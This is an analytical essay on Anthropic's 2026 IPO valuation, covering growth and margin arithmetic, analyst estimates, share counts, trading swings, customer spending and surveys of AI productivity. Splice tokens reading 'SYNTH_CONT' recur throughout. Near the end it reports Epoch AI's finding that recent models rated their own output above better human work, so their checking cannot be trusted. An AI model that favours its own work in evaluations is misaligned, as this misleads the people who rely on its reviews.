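Companies of this size have achieved such growth and profit margins before. Amazon's revenue rose from $74 billion in 2013 to $575 billion in 2023, or about 23% a year, though it kept only about 5% of its 2023 revenue as profit. Alphabet earned a profit margin of nearly 29% in 2024, but its revenue had grown by about 18% a year over the previous decade. Nvidia managed both, increasing its yearly revenue from $61 billion to more than $200 billion in two years and keeping more than half of the latter as profit. The IPO price was therefore not absurd, but Anthropic would have to match some of the most successful companies in history to justify it.

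The 30% margin may be harder to reach than the growth. It is about 38% before tax, so with a gross margin of 85%, Anthropic could spend 47% of its revenue on training, research, staff and everything else. In the third quarter it spent about 77% on these, excluding the donation charge.

Ritter set a lower requirement, telling Shao that a valuation above $1.4 trillion needs a path to at least $100 billion a year in after-tax profit. At 25 times profit, Anthropic would then be worth $2.5 trillion. An investor who bought at $1.4 trillion would earn about 12% a year if Anthropic reached that value in five years, or 6% a year if it took ten.

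### Two independent valuations

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, publishes valuations of well-known companies and has no stake in selling their shares. On October 28 he estimated that Anthropic was worth $1.48 trillion, almost exactly its eventual IPO valuation. His estimate is the best support for the price from any single source, partly because he was so critical of the company. He objected strongly to its voting structure and compared valuing it to using a kindergarten pupil's report card to decide how much to save for university.

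金融界's *幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) gives his main assumptions: revenue approaches $1 trillion by 2036, 27.5% of it is operating profit, investors want a return of about 9.7% a year, and Anthropic has to invest $1 for every $3 of extra revenue. He needs nearly twice as much revenue as the simple calculation to reach a similar value, because he assumes a lower margin and deducts the cost of expanding. His forecast implies revenue growth of about 31% a year from the third-quarter level.

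Damodaran also estimated 2036 revenue at $200 billion in the worst case and $1.5 trillion in the best. In the worst case, even with a 30% margin and a price of 25 times profit, the company would be worth $1.5 trillion in 2036, and buyers in the IPO would have gained nothing in ten years.

Morningstar's range is similarly wide. In *Anthropic*, Khan (2026) expects revenue to grow by 47% a year through 2031 and values each share at $92. His optimistic case, with growth above 60%, values it at $188. His pessimistic case values it at $25, with revenue growing by 22% a year as customers adopt AI more slowly and turn to cheap open models.

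In the calculation above, growth of 23% a year was enough to justify $83 a share. Khan's pessimistic case assumes growth nearly as fast, at 22%, but values the share at less than a third as much. If revenue is $52 billion in 2026, growth of 22% a year takes it to only about $140 billion in 2031, and it would then have to grow about 30% a year to reach $520 billion by 2036. To justify $83, growth of 23% a year has to last the whole decade and the company has to end it with high profits, even though that rate sounds modest for a company that has just grown twelvefold.

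Khan's numbers also show why a reasonable investor might buy a share that could easily lose most of its value. If the middle case has a 50% chance, the optimistic case 15% and the pessimistic case 35%, the average outcome is worth $83. So a buyer in the IPO could think the pessimistic case more than twice as likely as the optimistic one and still consider the price fair. For the average to reach $110, roughly the price on the first morning and again on December 1, the optimistic case needs a 32% chance and the pessimistic one 18%, with the middle case still at 50%.

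Khan thinks AI that improves itself could widen the range further. He notes that Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model research, and that the evaluator METR estimated that the company's pace of AI progress had roughly doubled in a year. He thinks even $188 could be too low if this continues and extends well beyond programming.

Khan kept his fair value estimate at $92 when trading began on November 19, though the shares opened above $100, and he rated its uncertainty "very high". His analysis supports buying at $83 much better than buying on the exchange that morning.

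### Profits in the 2030s

Nearly all of Anthropic's estimated value comes from profits it has yet to earn. Valuations like Khan's usually forecast each of the next several years and then add a terminal value, a single figure for all the years after that. Nizar Tarhuni of the data firm PitchBook said on December 7 that it is hard to persuade investors to buy an AI company when 80% of its value lies in the terminal value, in years 12 to 14 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Wall Street still can't price AI*).

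Tarhuni thinks Anthropic's high price can be excused because the company is growing like a young start-up despite its enormous size, so investors can rely on its cash flows in the second and third years. But the profits from those years account for very little of the price. If revenue grew by 23% a year from $68 billion while the profit margin rose steadily from zero to 30% over ten years, the first three years' profits would be worth about $16 billion today at a 10% discount rate, or about 1% of a $1.5 trillion price.

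Even with faster growth, Anthropic's profit would be small relative to its price. In August, Euronext's *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast* reported the revenue forecast behind the bankers' valuation. If Anthropic took in $195 billion in 2028 and kept 30% of it as profit, it would make about $58 billion, less than 4% of the IPO valuation.

The early years matter mainly as evidence about the later ones. A company that reaches $195 billion in sales in 2028 is much more likely to reach $520 billion in 2036 than one that stalls at $80 billion, which is why one quarter's results can move the share price so much. But early sales are weaker evidence about competition in the 2030s, which will decide the profit margin.

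Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, argues in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026) that trying to value the company is hopeless, because the inputs matter far more than the mathematics and nobody can describe the AI industry even five years from now. His own valuation, made without a model, is under $1 billion. He can't mean this literally, because Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. He is right about the inputs, but his objection weakens confident claims that the shares are overpriced as much as claims that they are cheap.

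### The leaders of 1999 and 2000

Some of the dot-com boom's leading companies had price-to-sales multiples close to Anthropic's. The table shows each company's valuation near its peak divided by four times its latest quarterly revenue. By the same measure, Anthropic's multiple was 22 at the offer price and about 30 at the first trade.

| Company and peak | Multiple of annualised revenue | Yearly revenue growth over the next ten years | Share price ten years later |
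|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, January 2000 | 155 | 27% | About 85% lower |
| Cisco, March 2000 | 32 | 8% | About two thirds lower |
| Microsoft, December 1999 | 25 | 11% | About half |
| Amazon, December 1999 | 14 | 31% | About a quarter higher |

Yahoo's revenue grew faster over ten years than Anthropic's would need to grow if Anthropic earned a 30% profit margin, but Yahoo's shareholders still lost most of their money because they had paid 155 times sales. Amazon's revenue grew even faster, but people who bought its shares at the peak earned only about 2% a year, partly because Amazon kept less than 4% of its 2009 revenue as profit. Fast growth will not be enough for Anthropic's shareholders unless its profit margin also rises.

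The comparison is partly unfair to Anthropic because the table shows the other companies at their highest prices, which people could identify only afterwards, and Anthropic at its IPO. Amazon's IPO in May 1997 valued it at only about 7 times annualised revenue.

Anthropic was also growing much faster than any of the four. Amazon's revenue rose by 169% in 1999, and Microsoft's by 16% in the financial year of its peak. A revenue multiple quickly goes out of date when a company grows this fast. If Anthropic meets Goldman's forecast for 2027, $1.5 trillion will be only 11 times that year's revenue.

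The table also makes Anthropic look better than its profits justify. Microsoft kept about 41% of its revenue as profit and Cisco about 14%, so their shareholders mainly needed growth to continue. Anthropic was roughly breaking even, so its shareholders need years of fast growth and a profit margin it has not come close to earning.

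## What the fall from $2 trillion shows

The valuation that investors discussed for Anthropic dropped from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion in mid-October, and dropped again in early November. These drops are weak evidence that a bubble was starting to deflate, because investors had only discussed the figures. Anthropic made its first public offer on November 10, when it published a price range, and eight days later it sold the shares for more than the top of that range.

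Optimistic investors and analysts repeated the $2 trillion projection over the summer, according to *Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO valuation* (Forlini, 2026). The $1.5 trillion figure comes from *Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown* (Vinn and Sen, 2026), a Reuters report of October 15, the day after the investor day. Three of the report's four anonymous sources said that some guests at the event had discussed a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Most of the guests were prominent investors who already had a stake in Anthropic, so they were not simply buyers hoping for a low price, though some may have wanted to buy more.

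The higher figure remained in use for a time after the lower one appeared. Anthropic left the price blank in its prospectus of October 26, and The New Indian Express' *Anthropic files for IPO, eyes up to $100 billion* (2026) still gave a range of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

### Why one price range produced several valuations

On November 10 Anthropic offered its shares at $70 to $78. Three reports gave different values for the company because they counted different shares, and all three are correct. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) put the value at up to $1.02 trillion. Chapman's *Anthropic seeks valuation of about $1.3 trillion* (2026) put it almost $300 billion higher, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic targets up to $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) gave the highest figure.

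Dividing $1.02 trillion by $78 gives about 13.1 billion shares. This matches the 13.09 billion shares that would exist after the sale, according to the filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). Forlini's range of $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion implies about 18 billion shares. At $74, the middle of the price range, 18 billion shares are worth $1.33 trillion, which explains Chapman's figure.

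The larger number is the fully diluted count. According to Bot Mutiny, an anonymous blog that shows its arithmetic, the filing lists another 1.77 billion shares that staff can buy with options and 1.07 billion that they will receive as awards. These bring the total to 15.9 billion, or $1.24 trillion at $78. About 2 billion shares remain unexplained. They may come from convertible securities or shares that Anthropic has set aside for future awards.

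The best share count for valuing the company lies between these two. Suppose a company has 100 shares trading at $80, and its staff have options to buy 20 more at $20 each. The existing shares are worth $8,000, and all 120 are worth $9,600. But the staff would pay the company $400 for their 20 shares, and it could use that money to buy back five shares at the market price, leaving 115 shares worth $9,200. Anthropic's share price has risen so fast that most of its staff can probably buy at far below $83, so the best count is likely to be closer to the larger one.

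Comparing valuations based on different share counts makes the fall look much worse than it was. Sorace (2026), in *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation*, compared the $1.02 trillion with the $1.5 trillion that investors had discussed in October, an apparent fall of nearly a third in four weeks. But valuations of private companies are usually fully diluted. If the $1.5 trillion was too, the top of the price range, counted the same way, was only 6% below it.

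Every step in the table below uses the same two share counts. In the three rows based on talk, the share price is the valuation divided by 18 billion shares.

| Date in 2026 | Type of figure | Price per share | Value of 18 billion shares (fully diluted) | Value of 13.4 billion shares (existing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early October | Talk | $111 | $2.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| October 14 | Talk | $83 | $1.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
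| After November 5 | Talk | $67 to $72 | $1.2 to $1.3 trillion | $0.9 to $1.0 trillion |
| November 10 | Offer | $70 to $78 | $1.26 to $1.40 trillion | $0.94 to $1.05 trillion |
| November 18 | Final offer price | $83.00 | $1.49 trillion | $1.11 trillion |
| November 19, first trade | Market price | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| November 19, close | Market price | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | $1.30 trillion |
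| November 24, close | Market price | $81.91 | $1.47 trillion | $1.10 trillion |
| November 30, close | Market price | $106.45 | $1.92 trillion | $1.43 trillion |
| December 3, close | Market price | $121.04 | $2.18 trillion | $1.62 trillion |

The count of existing shares is 13.4 billion instead of 13.1 billion because Anthropic enlarged the sale and the banks used their option to buy more shares. Those extra shares would also raise the later fully diluted valuations, but by less than 2%.

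On this basis, the guests at the investor day were discussing almost exactly the price Anthropic got five weeks later, and the first trade then matched the summer's $2 trillion. If the guests had counted only existing shares, $1.5 trillion would have been about $112 a share, and the later cut would have been much deeper. That seems less likely, because reporters who put the first trade at more than $2 trillion must have used the fully diluted count.

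A valuation after a share sale includes the money the company has just raised. Anthropic received about $92 billion from the IPO and sold another $26 billion of shares privately, at the same price, to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Without this cash, the offer price valued the business at a little under $1.4 trillion, over 40% more than in the May funding round. Quarterly revenue grew by a similar proportion between the second and third quarters, so the price rose about as fast as sales.

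### Why slower growth could cost $500 billion

At the investor day, Anthropic told guests that third-quarter revenue had grown 45%, to $16.8 billion. (The accounts it filed in November showed growth of 47%, to $17.0 billion.) Revenue had grown 144% in the second quarter. Vinn and Sen report that the slowdown disappointed some investors, even though the results eased worries about costs.

Anthropic's revenue could not keep growing by 144% a quarter. Four more quarters at that rate would have taken quarterly revenue to about $410 billion in the second quarter of 2027, far more than any company has ever reached. Anyone who thought Anthropic was worth $2 trillion must already have expected growth to slow, so the slowdown was a reason to cut the valuation only to the extent that it was sharper than they expected.

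Even a small surprise can change a valuation substantially, because growth compounds. At a 30% profit margin, the ten-year calculation above required growth of about 26% a year to justify $2 trillion and about 23% to justify $1.5 trillion. An investor who lowered the expected growth rate by about three percentage points would therefore have cut the valuation by $500 billion.

Other assumptions have a similar effect. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) calculated that even the May valuation of $965 billion required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. With a margin below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of the company's value fell by 70% to 81%. The 25% price cut after one slower quarter was mild by comparison.

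But the slowdown alone does not explain the October cut very well. The bankers' August valuation was based on forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. To reach that from the third-quarter figure, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by only about 15% a quarter, and it had just grown by 45%. The results did not make the 2028 forecast look unachievable, though investors could still have become less confident about the 2030s.

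Falling share prices elsewhere probably account for much of the rest. On October 15, the shares and bonds of the chip rental company CoreWeave fell sharply. The data centre operator SB Energy had postponed its listing in September, and the nuclear company Holtec had dropped its plans to go public. The Nasdaq Composite fell by roughly 14% between early October and November 18, when Anthropic set its price. The same percentage fall would have reduced Anthropic's valuation from $2 trillion to about $1.7 trillion, so the general fall in technology shares could explain about half of the difference between $2 trillion and the final price.

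An early figure for October suggests that growth had slowed again. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $80 billion at the end of that month, according to a *Wall Street Journal* source cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic IPO faces valuation cut after $2.5 trillion rout*. If revenue had kept growing at 47% a quarter, it would have reached about $88 billion. A figure just above $80 billion fits growth of a little under 30% a quarter. Mowshowitz had expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. The October figure is only weak evidence against his prediction, because one month's revenue can be unusually high or low and companies calculate annualised revenue in different ways. Growth of nearly 30% a quarter would still be about twice the rate needed to meet the bankers' forecast for 2028.

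### The market fall of November 5

On Thursday, November 5, companies on the Nasdaq lost about $2.5 trillion of market value, more than Anthropic has ever been worth. Two days earlier, the American midterm elections had strengthened politicians sceptical of the AI industry's expansion, and voters had approved restrictions that could make data centres harder to build.

Three large investors who planned to buy shares in the IPO then told the *Journal* that $1.5 trillion was too much, according to The Jerusalem Post. One suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion, or about $56 a share. Investors also suggested selling $80 billion of shares instead of $100 billion, and delaying the sale until the market recovered. Others did not want to assume a large cut before seeing October's results. By the following week, prospective buyers were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

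Hardly any of the bad news was about Anthropic's own sales. But when other companies' shares fall, investors have good reason to pay less for Anthropic's, even if their view of its prospects hasn't changed. A fund choosing between Anthropic and Nvidia will want a discount on Anthropic if Nvidia has just become 10% cheaper. Restrictions on data centres could also hurt Anthropic directly, since it already struggles to get enough computing power.

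The election results and the market fall are therefore evidence about the AI sector as a whole. Griffin, who had called the sector a partial bubble two weeks earlier, could reasonably count them as support for his view. They are much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic was overpriced at $1.5 trillion.

### A low range and a higher price

On November 9, the day before Anthropic published its offer, one of its representatives sent banks a document listing about 867 million shares at $70 to $80, then a second message saying that the pricing was wrong. The published offer was for 825 million shares at $70 to $78. Bot Mutiny cites a report by The Information that outside lawyers had sent the wrong documents. The two price ranges are also nearly the same, so the change is weak evidence of a panicked last-minute cut.

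Several investors told Forlini that the low range was deliberate. Lior Prosor of the venture capital firm Deep33 called it "a smart pricing strategy" that would give nervous buyers room for a gain. Darian Shirazi of Gradient said that a fall in the share price after an IPO usually brings months of bad press. A third investor, Aman Verjee, agreed that the lower valuation left room for the shares to rise, but he did not think the price was low only by choice. He said that the computing bills and slower growth had "given prospective buyers pause".

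The low price reduced the amount Anthropic raised. It sold about 1.4 billion new shares in the IPO and the private sale, so each dollar off the share price cost it about $1.4 billion. At the first day's closing price, the same shares would have brought in about $20 billion more. For a company that needed cash for its computing contracts, that is a lot to give up for good publicity, though a failed sale might have cost more.

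The bankers may already have been aiming above the low range by November 11, the day after the roadshow began, according to *Anthropic sets a $1.4 trillion IPO target* (Estrada, 2026). The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, still had the old range and number of shares. A day later, Anthropic sold 19% more shares than planned, at a price 12% above the middle of that range.

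### The first two weeks of trading

Before the shares listed, prices in grey markets, where people bet on what a new share will be worth, implied a rise of 27%, to about $105. The first trade was higher, at $111.50, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The price then fell close to $97 within about half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), on a day when the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.3%. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, gives a high of $115.10 and a close of $97.17.

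The index lost another 1,261 points, or about 5%, on November 20 (Venema's *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink* (2026)). On Monday, November 23, it rose by more than 6% because Nvidia's shares jumped 31% after a change of chief executive (财联社's *美股收盘* (2026)). Anthropic's shares fell on both days and again on Tuesday, when they closed at $81.91. On Wednesday they touched $73.85, 11% below the offer price.

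The seven co-founders' sale of nearly $2 billion of stock seems a poor explanation for the fall, though Faridi writes that investors were paying most attention to it. The amount matches the 23.6 million existing shares in the IPO, which Anthropic had disclosed on November 10, and those shares make up less than 0.2% of the company.

The shares recovered faster than they had fallen. They gained 11% on November 27, their best day until then (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026)). They gained another 16% on November 30 and closed at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), an automated news summary that cites CNBC. The November 30 gain added more than $250 billion to the fully diluted valuation, more than the whole company was worth in September 2025.

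快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026) reported that the shares closed at a record $121.04 on December 3. They had risen 48% from their close on November 24. Most of the rise had little to do with the wider market, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 32% between November 27 and December 3, while the Nasdaq Composite rose by less than 3%.

Anthropic published no new accounts during the recovery. AiSeek mentions speculation that the company was about to announce a discovery about encryption, and a forecast by the analyst Dan Ives that the shares would reach $120 by the end of the year. The shares passed that level three days later. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 index on December 21, and some traders may have bought early, knowing that index funds would have to buy. The small number of shares available to trade probably exaggerated the moves in both directions.

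By December 3, investors had traded about 2.3 billion shares at an average price of around $96, so the typical purchase on the exchange was up about a quarter. Anyone who bought at the first trade had to wait until December 2 for a close above the price they paid.

On December 4 the shares reached $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 within the first 17 minutes of trading, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. At that price Anthropic was still worth about $2.1 trillion. The Nasdaq Composite ended the day 2.4% lower. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter.

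### Deflation, bargaining or caution

If a bubble in Anthropic's shares had been deflating, each valuation should have been lower than the one before, large funds should have refused the asking price, and the shares should have stayed down once trading began. The valuations did fall between mid-October and November 9. But the funds then paid more than Anthropic had first asked, and the shares spent only a few days below $83 before rising to a record.

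Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote Bank, held a milder version of this view. She told Inquisitr that investors were reassessing Anthropic because they had started to care about its spending commitments as well as its growth. Those commitments are a sensible reason to pay less, but they were just as large on December 3, when the valuation was back above $2 trillion. Either investors decided within three weeks that Anthropic could afford the commitments, or the commitments were not the main reason for the lower valuation.

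Bargaining explains the talk in early November better. A fund that wants 60 million shares saves $780 million if the price is $70 instead of $83, and it loses nothing by anonymously telling a newspaper that the price is too high. If funds were bargaining, we would expect the low figures to come from people who planned to buy, to appear shortly before Anthropic set the price, and to disappear when the funds had to order. All three of these things happened. The investors who told the *Journal* that the valuation had to fall planned to buy shares in the sale, and the final price was above the range buyers had discussed a week or so earlier.

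Bargaining by the buyers and caution by Anthropic are hard to separate, because both lead to low figures before a sale and a higher price afterwards. The low price range came from Anthropic itself, so caution must have played some part, but people can call almost any low price cautious once the shares have gone up. The discount was also fairly small compared with the swings that followed. Some investors lost money in the first week, so if Anthropic chose $83 to prevent such losses, the choice did not work.

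Bargaining and caution don't explain why other AI companies' shares were falling at the same time, or why Anthropic's growth slowed. Most likely, real but modest bad news lowered the valuation from $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion in October. In November, investors' fear, bargaining and caution pushed the valuation under discussion below what the funds were willing to pay.

The fall from $2 trillion is weak evidence that Anthropic was in a bubble, and the return to that value is not evidence against one. The swings of late November are stronger evidence for the critics' view than the October cut is. Between November 25 and December 3 the price rose by 64% from its lowest point to its record close, with no new information about Anthropic's revenue or costs. It is hard to believe both prices were careful estimates of the company's future profits. The wide range of possible outcomes could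 justify some of the swing, but buyers mostly following the price would have produced the same pattern.

A better sign of a deflating bubble would be a long stretch below $83 while Anthropic's revenue kept growing, since investors would then be paying less and less for each dollar of sales. Four trading days after the listing, that looked quite possible, but by December 3 the shares would have had to fall 31% to return to the offer price.

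## Do customers get enough value to keep paying?

Optimists take Anthropic's $17.0 billion of third-quarter revenue as proof that companies find Claude useful. Critics suspect that much of it comes from experiments that companies will end once they look closely at their AI budgets. Total revenue can't settle this, because it includes both spending on failed experiments and spending on work that customers can no longer do without. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, published before the prospectus, suggested that customers had moved past isolated experiments, but described the revenue as repeatable but not necessarily contractual.

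### How companies pay for Claude

Most business revenue comes from charges per token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model for complex programming and office work, costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes, according to the research firm Sacra.

A short summary of a 1,500-word document uses about 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, which costs a little under two cents. An agent fixing a fault in a large program might take 50 steps and reread 100,000 tokens of code at each one, for a total of 5 million input tokens. If it also writes 50,000 tokens, the job costs $21 before any discount for repeated text.

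A company whose 1,000 employees each ask for 20 summaries a day pays about $360 a day. If 100 of its programmers then each start giving an agent ten repair jobs a day, the bill rises by $21,000 a day without a new contract or any new hires. The company can reverse most of that increase just as quickly by capping use or sending the easier jobs to a cheaper model.

Subscription revenue is steadier than revenue from usage-based charges. A standard seat on Anthropic's plan for teams costs $20 a month with annual billing. Large companies can pay the same amount per seat, plus a charge for the tokens they use. In the first nine months of 2026, usage-based charges brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion.

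*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases, 28% more than in June. But quarterly revenue grew by 47%, so the contracts equalled about 2.4 months of sales, down from 2.8.

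### A few large customers and millions of small ones

In 2025, two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $550 million, according to 量子位's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), which cites Reuters. Some investors guess that they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, programming tools that let users choose between Claude and rival models.

No customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The roughly 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the past year supplied 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Around 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

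The five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue over the nine months but only 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. If their share was also 29% in the second quarter, their spending rose only about 6% in the third quarter, while other customers' spending rose by more than 60%. This is a rough estimate from rounded percentages, but the largest customers' spending was almost certainly growing much more slowly than other customers' spending.

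That makes Anthropic less dependent on a few buyers. It may also mean that the most experienced buyers have learned to limit their bills, and that others will do the same in a year or two. Or one or two of the five may have moved some work to another supplier.

Anthropic also depends on a few sales channels. Online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft handled 48% of its first-half revenue, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). The buyers are other companies, but the three marketplace owners also sell competing models, so they have some reason to steer customers away from Claude.

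Another 5% to 7% of nine-month revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke Anthropic's rules. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which a developer asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If they are right, Anthropic can't count on keeping that revenue, and some of it came from people building cheaper alternatives to Claude.

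### What 900% retention means

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, according to Rijo. To calculate this, a company divides what its customers from a year ago spend now by what they spent then. Customers who have left are counted as spending nothing, and new customers are excluded.

For example, suppose ten customers each spent $1 million last year. This year, four have left, five still spend $1 million each and one spends $85 million. Together they spend $90 million, so net revenue retention is 900% even though four customers left. Lorica also points out that most of Anthropic's customers started by spending small amounts, which makes a ninefold increase easier.

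The figure is still good evidence that most of the revenue does not come from new customers' experiments. Third-quarter revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier. If spending by customers from a year earlier rose ninefold over a similar period, they supplied roughly three quarters of the total. A company might waste money on a trial for a few months, but it is less likely to increase its spending ninefold after a year of using the product.

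Customers seem to choose the best available model rather than stay with a particular version of Claude. According to Lorica, more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released within the previous six months. Customers who switch to new Claude models that quickly could probably switch to a rival's as well. Mowshowitz thinks some did, and partly blames slower third-quarter growth on customers' dislike of several Opus models and on an impressive OpenAI model.

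### How much comes from programming

In February 2026 Anthropic announced annualised revenue of $14 billion. Claude Code accounted for more than $2.5 billion of that, or about 18%. Programming's total share was higher, because products such as Cursor pay for Claude separately and resell it to programmers. Anthropic's annualised revenue has since passed $80 billion, so the February share may no longer hold.

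Employers still pay Anthropic little for office workers who don't write code, an average of less than $75 a month each on its plan for large companies, according to Rijo (2026) in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. An employee who costs $50 an hour would cover that by saving an hour and a half a month.

So the average office user costs little enough that a customer can keep paying even if the benefit is modest. But $75 a month is $900 a year, and at that price Anthropic would need almost 580 million users to reach the $520 billion of yearly revenue in the ten-year calculation above. It needs many office users to start handing over long tasks, as programmers have done.

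Lorica doubts that programmers are a good guide to what other customers will do. When software becomes cheaper to write, companies often write more of it. But an insurer that can process claims more cheaply does not receive more claims, so it may just spend less on processing them. Lorica sees Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, as the important test. Anthropic says in its prospectus that companies adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. That is encouraging, but it does not show how much those companies will spend on Cowork.

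### Spending limits and cheaper models

Complaints about AI bills had begun well before Griffin's interview. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described American companies as entering a phase of "sticker shock". OpenAI's Sam Altman called concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were beginning to realize how much they spent on Claude.

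The best-known example is a company that reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month. Landymore repeats the story without naming the company, so it is only an anecdote. The amount is possible, since it would have been about 13% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter, and one such month would not have put a customer above 10% of revenue for the year to September. But even if the story is true, it is weak evidence about a typical customer.

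Landymore also writes that customers have set tighter limits and started mixing in cheaper Chinese models, again without names. A few named companies have moved work to other models or chosen cheap ones, for different reasons:

- Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a *Forbes* report cited by Sacra.
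- Cursor built its own programming model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.
- Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, because it was good, fast and cheap.

Only the Airbnb case is clearly about price, and Airbnb was not leaving Claude. Spellbook left because its supplier had become a competitor, which could happen again as Anthropic enters more markets. Cursor's decision is probably the most worrying for Anthropic, because a company that resells AI pays for every token its users consume and so has a strong reason to use its own model where it can.

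Usage data are mixed. In one week in August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But counting tokens favours cheap models, because customers can process far more text with them for the same money. The ranking also leaves out the many large companies that don't buy through OpenRouter.

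These cases show that customers can leave, but they don't show that many have. Journalists are also more likely to report that a company has dropped an expensive supplier than that it has renewed a contract. Anthropic's sales outside its five largest customers grew by more than 60% in a quarter, which would have been very unlikely if deep cuts had been common.

### What companies say they gain

TechSpot reported that Griffin called American companies "very uneven" at getting value from AI, and survey results are broadly similar. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Axios reports that 40% of those companies had cut costs by less than 10%.

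A saving well below 10% could still be worth the money. The Fortune 500 companies that pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter, according to Fried. If AI saved such a company 1% of its costs, the saving would be more than ten times its bill from Anthropic, though the company would also have paid other suppliers and used staff time. Bain also sells advice on how to get more out of AI, so disappointing results are good for its business.

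*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) is a larger survey, by economists at several central banks and universities, of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their companies used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

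The executives expected more from the next three years, including a 1.4% rise in productivity. Across the whole American economy, that rise would be worth roughly $430 billion a year, less than the $520 billion that Anthropic alone would need annually by 2036. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic sells worldwide and has ten years rather than three. But customers won't pay more for AI than they gain from it, so the gains have to become much larger than the executives expected.

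The survey came out in February 2026, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue has more than tripled since the first quarter of the year. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the agents that companies now spend the most on. Executives may also be bad at judging AI's effect, as a series of controlled trials suggests.

METR, whose estimate of Anthropic's research pace appears above, ran the first of these in early 2025. It collected 246 real tasks from 16 experienced programmers and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. If skilled people can be that wrong about their own work, executives' impressions of AI's effect on a whole company are not very reliable, whether favorable or unfavorable.

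METR then repeated the trial with more programmers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reported that programmers from the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

Between 30% and 50% of the programmers also said they had held back some tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most with these tasks, so the trial probably understated the benefit. People who refuse to give up a tool even when paid to will probably press their employers to keep buying it.

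### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Much stronger models have appeared since then. In November, Epoch AI tested six recent ones on tasks from its staff's work and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

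Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But in research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a company can't safely leave the checking to them.

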